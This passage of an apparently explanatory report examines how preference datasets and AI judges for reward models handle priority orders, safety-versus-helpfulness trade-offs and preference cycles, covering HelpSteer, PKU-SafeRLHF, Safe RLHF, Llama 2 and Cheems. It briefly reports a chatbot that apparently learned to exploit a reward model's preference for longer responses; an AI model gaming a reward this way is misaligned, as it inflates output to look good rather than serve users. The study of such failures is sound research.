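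Grading each response once prevents cycles, but a five-point scale can hide differences that annotators notice when they compare responses side by side. In the same dataset, when two responses had the same helpfulness grade, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. NVIDIA also trained a reward model on pairwise preferences derived from the helpfulness grades, which scored 92.9% on RewardBench, compared with 93.7% for the model trained on direct comparisons.

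### What annotators wrote about their choices

Wang and colleagues also used an AI model to classify the written justifications. It labelled 77.5% as discussing helpfulness, 61.4% correctness, 30.3% coherence, 23.6% verbosity and 8.0% complexity. Only 5.9% discussed qualities such as friendliness, humour or persuasiveness. The researchers took this as a sign that their guidance had kept annotators focused on substance.

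Keyword counts gave much less stable results. In 2024, NVIDIA found words related to correctness in 12.9% of the justifications and words related to coherence in 3.5%. In 2025, Wang and colleagues reported 67.7% and 66.5% for the same dataset, using the same word lists. These results differ so much that neither count is good evidence of how much each attribute mattered.

Even an accurate count wouldn't show whether annotators followed the order, because how often they mention an attribute depends partly on how often the responses differ on it. NVIDIA suspected, for instance, that annotators rarely mentioned coherence because most of the responses were coherent. A better test would be to take only the pairs in which one response is more accurate and the other is better formatted, and count how often annotators prefer the more accurate one.

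Li (2025) predicted the annotators' verdicts from the grades using a decision tree, which sorts pairs by one difference in grades at a time, limited to three levels. The tree split pairs first by helpfulness, then by correctness and then by coherence, while verbosity had little influence. This resembles a priority order, but the helpfulness grade is an overall judgment that can already reflect correctness and clarity, so the tree doesn't show that annotators considered one attribute at a time.

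### The 2025 revision

HelpSteer3-Preference contains more than 40,000 pairs, covering general questions, science, programming and 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 people annotated the pairs. Annotators still had to choose a winner, but NVIDIA had changed the order of priorities.

| Level | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction following | Overall helpfulness |
| 2 | Correctness | Correctness and completeness, including instruction following |
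| 3 | Formatting | Coherence and clarity, including formatting |
| 4 | Clarity | Length |
| 5 | Length, as a tie-break | Complexity of language |

Under the 2025 guidelines, the overall helpfulness grade takes all the other attributes into account. Annotators therefore weigh the attributes against each other at the top level, and the lower levels matter mainly when two responses are about equally helpful overall. A response with a small factual error can now win if it is better overall, whereas in 2024 such an error was supposed to outweigh any advantage in formatting or clarity.

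The strength of a preference now depends on the gap in helpfulness. Annotators can choose "slightly better" for a gap of up to one point, "better" for one or two points, and "much better" for two or more. The new guidelines also drop the rule that kept annotators from choosing "slightly better" when responses differed in instruction following or correctness. An annotator who prefers the bridge history with the right opening year can now rate it "slightly better".

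If annotators grade each response once, choose the one with the higher helpfulness grade and break ties using a strict order of the other grades, they cannot produce a cycle. But the guidelines only require the helpfulness grades to be "consistent with preference ranking". An annotator could satisfy this by choosing a winner first and then adjusting the grades to match. With more than two responses, those adjustments might differ from pair to pair, which could bring cycles back.

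Under the 2025 guidelines, annotators must also weigh mistakes within the correctness level, judging their total impact instead of counting them. In the example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and the city wrong. The other names England but gets the date and the city right. Annotators should prefer the first response, even though it has more mistakes, because it answers the question.

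Wang and colleagues give no reason for the new order and say only that they built on the earlier guidelines. Some of the 2024 results may have encouraged the change. The annotators' preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the gap in helpfulness grades. A reward model trained only on helpfulness grades also scored 93.0% on RewardBench, compared with 92.4% for one trained on all five attributes.

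There is little evidence about which order works better. NVIDIA trained the same language model on the 2024 data and on the general English part of the 2025 data. The two versions scored 77.3% and 77.1% on RM-Bench, and 64.5% and 67.5% on its hard cases. But the datasets also differ in size, prompts and responses, so these results don't isolate the effect of the order.

A reward model can learn to favour an attribute even when the guidelines rank it low. Under the 2025 guidelines, length should usually have no direct effect on the ranking, and annotators should slightly prefer the shorter of two tied responses. Even so, the preferred responses to general questions were 8.7% longer on average, perhaps because they contained more useful information. When NVIDIA used a reward model trained on the English data to train a chatbot, the chatbot's average response on one benchmark grew from about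 1,830 characters to 6,920. Wang and colleagues suspect that the chatbot had learned to exploit the preference for longer responses.

For programming tasks, NVIDIA also asked annotators to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed established style rules. A reward model trained only on the programming data did poorly on tests that scored code only on correctness, and the researchers suggest that the emphasis on style may be the reason.

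### Why these datasets cannot show a cycle

A preference cycle needs at least three responses to the same prompt, and both datasets have only two. Several annotators judge each pair, but their judgments only show whether they agree about A and B, not whether an annotator who prefers A to B would also prefer B to C and C to A. Once NVIDIA has combined the annotations into one verdict for each pair, it is always possible to assign scores that match every verdict, so the absence of cycles doesn't show whether the priority order works.

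The same limit applies to tests on separate pairs. Li's reward model, which uses a decision tree to compare the attribute scores of two responses, reached 95.4% on RewardBench. Its choice between responses depends on whether the score differences exceed certain thresholds, so it could produce cycles in the same way as a tolerance, and a high score on separate pairs can't rule this out.

Cycles can appear later, when a model trained on such pairs has to compare more responses. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on one of NVIDIA's newer language models, describes an AI judge trained partly on HelpSteer3 data. The judge scores two responses individually for helpfulness and then ranks them. During training, it compares every pair of responses to each prompt. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports using 16 responses per prompt for part of its training. With that many responses, the judge would compare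 120 pairs, and any of the 560 possible triples could form a cycle.

NVIDIA could test its priority order the same way as OpenAI's exception, by having annotators compare three or more responses in separate pairs, with and without the order in their guidelines.

### Safety outside the order

Neither order includes safety. NVIDIA excluded harmful and illegal content from the 2024 dataset. For the 2025 dataset, it used automated and manual checks to remove potentially unsafe prompts and responses before annotation. Annotators also had to flag and skip any remaining requests for unsafe content, as well as requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. They had to do this even if the user seemed well-intentioned, such as a novelist asking how a character might build a bomb.

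Annotators therefore rarely had to choose between a safer response and a more helpful one. The order gives them no guidance on that choice, and their verdicts are little evidence of how they would make it.

NVIDIA adds safety through other data. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, it trained an AI judge on HelpSteer3, votes from Chatbot Arena and a separate set of synthetic safety examples. How the judge weighs safety against helpfulness presumably depends on the content and number of those examples, since the HelpSteer guidelines don't rank one above the other.

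## PKU-SafeRLHF and Cheems: separate labels and grading before comparison

NVIDIA removed unsafe prompts, whereas *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) collected prompts that invite harmful answers. For each pair of responses, annotators judged separately which was more helpful and which was safer. They didn't weigh safety against helpfulness in either judgment, so this trade-off cannot produce preference cycles in the labels. Engineers settle the trade-off later, during training.

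Cheems, a Chinese project from 2025, keeps a single overall verdict, but its annotators first score each response and then compare only those with equal scores.

### Separate labels for safety and helpfulness

Ji and colleagues gathered about 44,600 prompts, most of them written by language models, and 265,000 responses from models based on Meta's Llama. Annotators first checked each response against 19 categories of harm, including violence, cybercrime, privacy violation and copyright. A response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category, so a refusal to help with a dangerous request is safe. Unsafe responses also get a severity level.

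| Severity | Typical harm | Share of unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight or brief, and people can deal with it themselves | 13.5% |
| Moderate | Serious for individuals or limited for groups, and calls for professional or government help | 72.5% |
| Severe | Widespread and lasting, and calls for a national or international response | 14% |

The shares come from a later version of the paper, *PKU-SAFERLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025). Two unsafe responses drawn at random would have the same level about 56% of the time, so comparing levels alone would leave many ties.

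In the second stage, annotators compared the responses in 166,800 pairs. The guidelines require them to choose the safer response even when both have the same severity level, unless the content is very similar. In one published example, two responses explain how to break into a government database. Annotators rated both as severe, but found the first more helpful and the second safer.

This makes the safety label more detailed than the severity levels, but the label can contain cycles if annotators apply the majority rule to the 19 categories. Some categories also overlap (economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55), so a count could include the same harm twice. The guidelines tell annotators to judge overall safety, which avoids the majority rule if they weigh the harms the same way for every pair.

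### Accuracy first within helpfulness

Ji and colleagues' helpfulness label has its own order of priority: accuracy, then information, then instruction following. An accurate list with the wrong kind of lettering therefore ranks above an inaccurate list with the right kind. NVIDIA's 2024 order put instruction following above correctness.

The guidelines are less clear about how large a difference in accuracy must be to decide a comparison. Under one part, annotators prefer the more accurate response, so even a slight difference would be enough. Under another, accuracy is pass or fail, and a response that is mainly correct but has a mistake in supplementary content fails. A detailed history of a bridge with one wrong date in an aside would then lose to a brief history with no mistakes. If both histories contain a mistake, annotators mark the pair as invalid, so the dataset loses some comparisons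 between good but imperfect responses.

Annotators also remove pairs that are nearly identical, such as "apple" with and without a full stop, and pairs where the choice is purely a matter of taste. This keeps some arbitrary judgments out of the data.

Harm doesn't count against a response in the helpfulness label. In the guidelines' example, a complete and accurate answer about how to make a bomb does perfectly on accuracy, information and instruction following but poorly on safety. A chatbot trained on the helpfulness label alone would learn to give such answers, so its safety depends on how the developer uses the other label.

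### Evidence on separate and combined labels

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had already tested separate labels in *Safe RLHF*, a project from the same research group. Their annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. When annotators instead gave a single combined preference on responses from the project's first round, agreement fell to 61.7%, and the researchers' approval rate in spot checks fell from at least 90% to below 80%.

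Under the rough calculation used for Boubdir and colleagues' annotators, random error would produce cycles in about 19% of triples for the combined label, 15.5% for helpfulness and 17% for safety. Some of the extra disagreement on the combined label presumably came from annotators who weighed safety and helpfulness differently, a problem separate labels avoid. But this comparison slightly overstates the advantage of separate labels, because a developer needs both. If disagreements on the two were independent, a pair of annotators would agree on both only 46% of the time.

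Ji and colleagues collected both combined and separate preferences, and used each kind to train three Alpaca models. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original.

| Model | Helpfulness, combined label | Helpfulness, separate labels | Harmlessness, combined label | Harmlessness, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
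| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate labels did better in every case, although the gain in harmlessness for Alpaca1 was only 0.4 points. But Ji and colleagues changed the training method along with the labels. They trained on the combined label with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and on the separate labels with Safe RLHF, which also learns from the safe-or-unsafe labels. The results support using separate labels with Safe RLHF, but they don't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels.

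### How Safe RLHF turns the safety label into a limit

Dai and colleagues train two models on the separate labels. A reward model gives each response a score R for helpfulness, and a cost model gives it a score C for harm. The cost model learns from comparisons and from the safe-or-unsafe labels, which push the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. The formula for the safe-or-unsafe labels is the Bradley-Terry formula, with each response compared to an imaginary one whose cost is exactly zero. A response with a cost of −3 therefore has a 95% chance of being less harmful than the imaginary one.

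The original goal was to make responses as helpful as possible while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. This is a priority order with a pass mark. Guaranteeing it for every possible response is hard with reinforcement learning, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead:

maximise average R, subject to average C ≤ −d

The engineers choose d. Dai and colleagues set the limit −d at 0 in the first round of training and at −3 in the second and third. Because the limit applies to the average cost, a chatbot can meet it and still give some harmful responses. If nine responses have a cost of −4 and one has a cost of 6, the average is −3, which meets the stricter limit even though the tenth response is clearly harmful.

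To enforce the limit, training rewards the chatbot for a high value of

R − λC

The multiplier λ sets how many points of helpfulness offset one point of harm. It rises when the average harm score is above the limit and falls when it is below. At any point in training, λ is the same for all responses, so the formula is a weighted total and cannot produce a cycle. But the ranking of two responses can reverse as λ changes during training.

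Suppose response A has a cost of −0.1 and a helpfulness score of 1, while B has a cost of 0.1 and a helpfulness score of 4. A cost limit on every response would allow A and rule out B, however helpful B was. With λ at 1, the formula scores A at 1.1 and B at 3.9, so it prefers B. It would prefer A only if λ were above 15. The limit on average cost therefore treats a small cost difference across the boundary much like the same difference anywhere else.

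However, the cost model may not assign similar costs to two responses that are almost equally harmful. If annotators label one safe and the other unsafe, training pushes their costs apart. The model also classified only 85% and 86% of test responses correctly in the second and third rounds, down from 96% in the first.

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small open model. According to human annotators, the share of harmful responses to the test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5% over three rounds of training, and helpfulness improved too. In the third round, the model was already safe enough, so training mostly maintained its harmlessness instead of increasing it, whereas a strict priority order would have kept putting safety first.

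The researchers also tried seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one attribute at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but improved the model less than Safe RLHF did, as judged by GPT-4. This is evidence for adjusting the weight during training, but the test does not compare Safe RLHF with a strict order.

Several later methods address the weakness of limiting only average cost. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) distinguishes a limit on average cost from a requirement that each response have a cost of zero or less. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and uses a framework that guarantees this with a stated probability.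 *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model writes its response.

### The threshold in Llama 2

Meta used a more abrupt rule for an older family of models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, which each score a response between 0 and 1. Meta kept them separate partly because a single model would have to learn both to choose the better response and to tell hostile prompts from ordinary ones.

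During reinforcement learning, Meta used only the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as likely to draw out unsafe responses, or if the response's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used only the helpfulness score. Each response therefore had one score, which rules out cycles, but the score could jump at the threshold.

Suppose two responses to an untagged prompt have safety scores of 0.16 and 0.14, and helpfulness scores of 0.6 and 0.9. The first passes the threshold, so the rule uses its helpfulness score of 0.6. The second fails, so the rule uses its safety score of 0.14 and ignores its greater helpfulness. Meta converted these scores to log-odds before rescaling them for training. On the log-odds scale, the two responses differ by 0.16 in safety, but the scores the rule gives them differ by 2.2.

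The rule doesn't always favour the safer response, because it compares a safety score with a helpfulness score. If the first response had a helpfulness score of only 0.1, it would lose to the second, which has a safety score of 0.14, even though the second failed the safety test. With a true pass mark, every response that fails would rank below every response that passes.

The table shows how each rule treats two responses that are almost equally safe when the slightly less safe one is much more helpful.

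| Rule | On opposite sides of the limit | Both on the safe side |
|---|---|---|
| Harm limit on every response | The safer one wins | The more helpful one wins |
| Safe RLHF's average limit | The more helpful one wins unless λ is very high | The more helpful one wins unless λ is very high |
| Llama 2, untagged prompt | The safer one usually wins | The more helpful one wins |
| Llama 2, tagged prompt | The safer one wins | The safer one wins |

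On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. On untagged prompts, the rule would score the other 45% on helpfulness alone. A higher threshold would catch more of them but also flag more safe responses. The reward models were most accurate on pairs in which annotators found one response significantly better, and least accurate on pairs with only a slight difference.

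### How Cheems combines scores and comparisons

*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou et al., 2025) presents a benchmark for Chinese reward models and preference data for training them. The benchmark contains 2,492 prompts with five responses each. Annotators consider harmlessness, truthfulness and helpfulness, but give each response a single score from 0 to 5. A 3 means the response basically meets the user's needs, and a 5 means it is outstanding. Harmful content is one of the severe errors that earn a 0. For other responses, annotators decide for themselves how to weigh the three attributes.

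Annotators then compare only responses with the same score, judging overall preference without detailed criteria, and may call two responses equal. Finally, they combine the verdicts into a ranking, check it against the scores and resolve any contradictions.

For example, if three responses score 4, 4 and 3, the annotator makes one comparison instead of three, because both 4s already rank above the 3. The scores prevent cycles among responses with different scores, as grading before comparison does in a strict priority order. If all three responses score 4, the pairwise comparisons could still form a cycle, but the annotator has to resolve it to write a ranking.

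Comparing responses within a level can reveal differences that the six-point scale does not capture, but a small difference that puts two responses in different levels still decides their ranking.

The benchmark as a whole can contain cycles because no single annotator ranks all five responses. Wen and colleagues split the work into five tasks and gave them to different annotators. Each task has three responses that would be neighbours if the five were arranged in a circle, so together the tasks cover all ten pairs, five of them twice. One annotator may give a response a 4 while another gives it a 3, so rankings that are each consistent can conflict when combined.

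### Merging contradictory verdicts into ties

Wen and colleagues resolve these conflicts with an algorithm. It draws an arrow from each preferred response to the one it beat, and arrows in both directions for a tie. It then searches for loops, merges the responses in each loop into one tied group, and repeats until no loops remain. The resulting ranking may contain ties.

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the algorithm ranks all three equal. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the cycle gives the same result, and the tie avoids an arbitrary choice of winner. But one mistaken judgment can erase a lot of information. Suppose five responses have a clear order from A to E, and annotators get nine of the ten pairs right but put E above A. That mistake creates a loop through all five responses, so the algorithm ranks them all equal.

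The algorithm also makes ties transitive, so a chain of near-ties can hide an obvious difference. If annotators call A and B equal, and B and C equal, all three end up tied, even if an annotator clearly preferred A to C.

About 32% of pairs on prompts from public datasets and about 27% on prompts from real users ended as ties. These figures follow from the number of comparisons that remained, and they include both ties that annotators chose and ties that the algorithm created.

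Wen and colleagues also report a conflict ratio, which compares the original annotations with the final ranking. The ratio was 0.20 on the public prompts and 0.22 on the users' prompts for human annotators, and 0.26 and 0.32 for GPT-4o. The lower human ratios don't show that scoring first reduces contradictions, because GPT-4o compared every pair separately, while people scored responses and worked in groups of three. A direct test would have people annotate the same responses with and without the scoring step. The ratio also isn't comparable with the cycle rates in earlier sections, because it doesn't measure the share of triples that form a cycle.

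Wen and colleagues might have prevented many of these conflicts by averaging each response's scores across tasks before ranking. Every response would then have had one score, and only exact ties would have needed a comparison.

### How well the resulting reward model did

For the training data, Wen and colleagues combined human annotations on 3,260 prompts with GPT-4o's on 27,861. They used a reward model trained on the human annotations to filter GPT-4o's verdicts and remove cycles. Filtering raised the accuracy of a reward model trained on GPT-4o's data from 77.8% to 83.7% on the public prompts, and from 74.3% to 82.1% on the users' prompts. The filter probably also removed many ordinary mistakes, so the gain doesn't measure the harm from cycles alone.

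The reward model trained on all the data reached 85.7% and 83.2%, compared with 75.4% and 74.8% for the best existing model. Training on the human annotations alone gave 85.2% and 82.3%, so most of the advantage came from the smaller, human part of the data. Wen and colleagues used the same annotation procedure for the human training data and the benchmark, which may also explain some of the advantage.

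### The cost of labels and the choice of trade-off

Both designs require more work than a single verdict. For each pair in PKU-SafeRLHF, an annotator must check both responses against 19 categories, assign a severity level to any unsafe response, and make separate choices on helpfulness and safety. The combined preference adds a third choice. Ji and colleagues employed 28 annotators and an eight-person quality team, and used GPT-4 to suggest labels and do the first round of checks.

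Dai and colleagues found that annotators could have trouble understanding artificially separated attributes, so they wrote one guide to the harm categories and another to the difference between helpfulness and harmlessness. Only 70 of about 200 candidates passed their entry test.

Wen and colleagues' 29 annotators each completed about 40 comparisons of three responses per day. At that rate, one annotator would need about 310 days to go through the benchmark once. Two people annotated each prompt independently, so the total was about 620 days of work, or roughly a month for the whole team, not counting reviews.

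PKU-SafeRLHF requires extra labels, but they let a developer change the trade-off without annotating the data again. Dai and colleagues tightened their limit from 0 to −3 without asking annotators to put more weight on safety. If annotators had given only combined preferences under a fixed order, changing that order would have required new labels.

The drawback is that annotators no longer help decide how much weight safety gets. Engineers decide this when they choose the limit on average cost, or a threshold such as Llama 2's 0.15, and a small change to either can affect many responses. Cheems leaves the decision with annotators, but its single score doesn't show how they weighed the attributes.

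A developer could check the engineers' choice against PKU-SafeRLHF's combined preferences by taking the pairs in which one response is safer and the other more helpful, and counting how often annotators preferred the safer one overall. Splitting the count by severity level would show whether annotators gave more weight to safety when the potential harm was greater.

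## AI judges: cycles that remain when each quality is judged separately

Raters who label safety and helpfulness separately, as Ji and colleagues' annotators did, cannot produce cycles by trading one off against the other, but their safety verdicts alone can still form a cycle. A strict priority order with safety first would carry that cycle into the overall verdicts. AI judges can be used to measure how often this happens, because they can cheaply compare every pair in a large set of responses. In the tests published so far, AI judges still contradicted themselves when they considered one quality at a time.

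### A whole checklist or one item at a time

*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same AI judge on overall and item-by-item comparisons. It used WildChecklists, a dataset in which a language model has written a separate checklist for each user's request. A small chatbot, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote several responses to each of 100 prompts, and a larger model, Qwen3-14B, judged them in pairs. In one condition, the judge saw the whole checklist and gave a single score for how strongly it preferred one response. In the other, it compared the responses on each item independently.

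The researchers counted how often the verdicts contained a cycle of any length, and how often no response beat all the others. The two counts can differ because a cycle among the weaker responses can still leave a clear winner. A developer who only wants the best response can ignore such a cycle, but it matters when training a reward model, which learns from every pair.

Once the judge had enough responses to compare, it often produced cycles in both conditions. Judging item by item made both problems less common but eliminated neither. Xu and colleagues had already reported cyclic verdicts from AI judges in *Investigating non-transitivity in LLM-as-a-judge* (2025).

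The improvement suggests that some cycles came from how the judge combined the items. However, the item-by-item result is an average over items, which makes the remaining problem look smaller than it is. Suppose a checklist has five items, and the verdicts on each item contain a cycle on 10% of prompts, independently of the others. The average is 10%, but 41% of prompts have a cycle on at least one item.

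Under a strict order, a cycle on the top item always produces a cycle in the overall verdicts, while a cycle on a lower item does so only if the responses tie on everything above it. A developer would therefore need to know how often cycles occur on the top item, which an average across items doesn't show.

Pokharel and colleagues' comparisons each used a single criterion, vulnerability for households and urgency for patients. The consistency scores imply that between 2% and 5% of triples were cyclic, compared with 25% for pure guessing. Each criterion still combined many facts. The household questionnaires, for example, had between 35 and 54 questions. A model that weighted the answers differently from pair to pair could produce a cycle within one criterion.

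Cycles may also be concentrated in a few cases. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), AI judges assessed texts on coherence alone. For every judge, at least half of the documents had no violations of transitivity, but a minority had severe ones. A developer who found the same pattern could have people regrade the responses to the few prompts with severe violations.

### Circular verdicts and inconsistent ties

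A judge that can declare ties can be inconsistent in more ways. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) call verdicts circular if A beats B and B beats C, but C either beats A (a full cycle) or ties with it. Verdicts can also contain inconsistent ties, where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C don't tie.

If each of three pairs can receive three possible verdicts, there are 27 combinations of verdicts. Of these, 14 violate transitivity, but only two are full cycles. A judge that picked verdicts at random would therefore violate transitivity in 52% of triples but produce a full cycle in only 7%. Rates that count every violation will look much higher than rates that count only full cycles.

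Even so, any violation of transitivity can produce a cycle under a strict priority order, because a tie on one attribute leaves the decision to the next. Suppose the judge rates A safer than B and B safer than C, but rates A and C equally safe. If it also rates C more honest than A, C beats A and completes a cycle.

Inconsistent ties can produce cycles just as a tolerance does, although nobody has told the judge to ignore small differences.

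Wang and colleagues measured these violations for single qualities by having three AI judges compare responses to 120 questions from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The judges had separate instructions for factuality, coherence and helpfulness. The table gives the average share of triples and of sets of four responses that contained a violation, with ordinary judging and with the researchers' own remedy.

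| Judge | Triples | Triples, with remedy | Sets of four | Sets of four, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 19.6% | 8.2% | 48.8% | 22.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17.4% | 7.9% | 42.6% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.3% | 5.5% | 44.7% | 16.2% |

Most of the violations Wang and colleagues found were inconsistent ties, so full cycles were presumably much rarer than these figures suggest. Their procedure also created some of the ties. The judge compared each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped, and the researchers recorded a tie if the two verdicts differed. A judge that simply picked whichever response came first would therefore appear to rate the two equally.

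In a larger experiment with overall verdicts, Llama 3.1 70B violated transitivity in 7.2% of sets of four, compared with 44.7% for single qualities. GPT-4o did so in 11.7%, and the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B in 32.4%. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found fewer cycles when the judge considered items separately. Their result is better evidence about the effect of separating the items, because they compared the two ways of judging on the same prompts. The two experiments in *TrustJudge* used different questions and responses, and judges may also tie more often on a single quality, for instance when two answers are both accurate.

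### What happens when a remedy removes the ties

Wang and colleagues' main remedy adds up the probabilities that the judge assigns to each verdict across both presentation orders. Suppose that when A comes first, the judge gives a 45% chance to A, 20% to a tie and 35% to B. When B comes first, it gives 30% to A, 20% to a tie and 50% to B. The ordinary procedure records a tie because the most likely verdict changes with the order. Under the remedy, the totals are 75 for A, 40 for a tie and 85 for B, so B wins.

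This reduced violations in GPT-4o's overall verdicts from 11.7% to 2.8% of sets of four. The model's agreement with verdicts that people had checked rose from 78.7% to 81.5%.

If ties are removed under a strict priority order, however, slight leanings on safety would decide nearly every verdict. Wang and colleagues let users restore ties by choosing a tolerance, but this can also bring back cycles.

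Grading each response once would guarantee transitive verdicts, but they would often differ from the same judge's direct comparisons. GPT-4o's grades on a five-point scale conflicted with its comparisons in 28% of pairs. When the three judges in the table assessed single qualities, their grades and comparisons conflicted in 46% to 52% of pairs. Part of the conflict comes from the coarse scale, because these figures include pairs in which the judge gave both responses the same grade but preferred one in direct comparison. Wang and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's rate to 22.6% by using a 100-point scale and averaging over the judge's possible grades.

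### Holding the judge's criteria fixed

A priority order is meant to stop raters from changing their criteria between pairs. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a related remedy by having AI judges write a list of criteria once for each question and then use it for every pair of answers. This reduced by 16.1% the share of verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places, and by 11.0% the number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking.

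The second measure mostly reflects verdicts that changed with swapping, rather than cycles. Each question had six answers, which make 15 pairs, and every pair with conflicting verdicts needs at least one correction. On a set of answers of similar quality, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed its verdict on 25% of pairs, or 3.75 per question. A consistent ranking needed 4.08 corrections per question, about 0.3 more. Since the fixed criteria reduced the effect of swapping by more than they reduced the total number of corrections, the experiment doesn't show that they made cycles less common. It also didn't compare ranked criteria with unranked ones.

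Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict more often when the answers were similar. The 25% rate is for six answers from a single model. When six models of varying ability wrote the answers, the rate was only 7% of pairs. Training a chatbot with a judge is closer to the single-model case, because the judge compares responses from the same chatbot.

Feng and colleagues also found that combining the verdicts of different models usually improved consistency, by up to 15%, but having copies of one model debate usually reduced it. More reasoning helped one model slightly. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found violations in 44.6% of sets of four for a version of Llama trained for reasoning, compared with 20.3% for an ordinary Llama of the same size. They suspected that training on mathematics had damaged the reasoning model's ability to judge.

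People were not fully consistent either. Twenty graduate students judged some of the same answers, and swapping the order within a pair of similar answers changed the verdict 33% of the time. But different students judged the two orders, so this figure includes ordinary disagreement between people.

Pokharel and colleagues suggest testing a judge before relying on it. Comparing every pair in a sample of 30 cases takes 435 comparisons and shows roughly how often the judge's verdicts form cycles. If the rate is high, collecting more comparisons from the same judge will not solve the problem.

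### Training for the weakest item

Zhang and colleagues instead train the chatbot without ranking the responses. Their method, PROSPER, builds on how game theory handles rock-paper-scissors. No move beats both of the others, but a player who chooses each move a third of the time does equally well against any opponent. A chatbot can similarly aim for the mix of responses that does best against its toughest opponent, even if the judge's preferences are cyclic.

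With several items, an opponent that can freely choose both the response and the item is too strong. In the example from the first section, A is the safest response, B the most honest and C the most helpful, so the opponent can always pick a response and the item on which it is best. A chatbot that gives each response a third of the time scores only 17% against this opponent, counting ties as half a win, and no other mix does better. PROSPER therefore penalises the opponent for moving away from a reference model, the chatbot before training.

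For each prompt, this gives the chatbot a value on item k:

Vₖ = −β log E[exp(−Pₖ(y′)/β)]

Pₖ(y′) is the chance that the chatbot beats a response y′ from the reference model on item k, and E is the average over such responses. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is very large, Vₖ is the chatbot's average win rate. A smaller β gives more weight to the responses the chatbot is least likely to beat.

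Suppose that on safety the chatbot beats one reference response 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, while on honesty it beats each 70% of the time. Its average is 70% on both. With β at 0.1, however, its value is 0.57 on safety and 0.70 on honesty. Training then makes responses that do well on safety more likely, because safety has the lower value. After the update, another quality may have the lowest value.

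PROSPER therefore needs no priority order, but it also doesn't give safety special status. If layout is the chatbot's weakest item, training focuses on layout, even if the developer cares far more about safety.

The table shows results for a chatbot with 7 billion parameters on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval, a benchmark for following instructions. GPT-5 mini judged the responses, and higher scores are better.

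| Training | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 42.4 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER, one verdict on the checklist | 44.2 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER, fixed opponent | 47.6 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

RLCF, an earlier method, grades each response on every item and adds up the grades using weights chosen for the prompt. Once the weights are fixed, these totals cannot form a cycle, yet RLCF did worse than PROSPER on all four measures. Avoiding cycles is therefore not enough to make a training signal good. But the result doesn't show that cycles are harmless, because the two methods also differ in other ways, such as whether the judge grades responses or compares them. Zhang and colleagues also tested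 the version of RLCF its developers released. Its length-adjusted AlpacaEval score was 28.1, well above the 17.2 in the table but still below PROSPER's.

Using separate verdicts instead of one verdict on the checklist raised the Arena-Hard scores by 4 to 5 points but made almost no difference on AlpacaEval. For a smaller chatbot with 3 billion parameters, separate verdicts did better on all four measures, by 1.2 to 13.5 points. Zhang and colleagues did not train a chatbot under a priority order, so the results don't show whether PROSPER would do better than a priority order.

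### Why transitive verdicts can be misleading

A judge may lack a stable set of priorities even if its pooled verdicts contain no cycles. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) show why. They gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Each described a violation of one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being.

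The researchers used six groups of seven descriptions, from the most to the least severe. Each group makes 21 pairs, and they presented every pair in both orders. This gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 across the five models. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model before it wrote anything, so they had to run the models without reasoning.

They then tested each set in three ways:

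| Test | What the choices must fit | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility | One ranking, followed at least 50% of the time on every pair | 36 of 60 |
| High certainty | One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Random utility | A mixture of rankings, each transitive | 13 of 60 |

The first result is far better than chance, since coin flips would fit a single ranking in only about 1 in 400 sets. The test is also strict, because a set fails if even one of its 35 triples is cyclic. GPT-5.2 did best, passing in 10 of its 12 sets.

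But the rankings were unstable. In 26 of 30 cases, presenting the same pairs in the opposite order changed the ranking or the violations of transitivity. In one group, Grok moved physical care from the worst violation to the second least serious.

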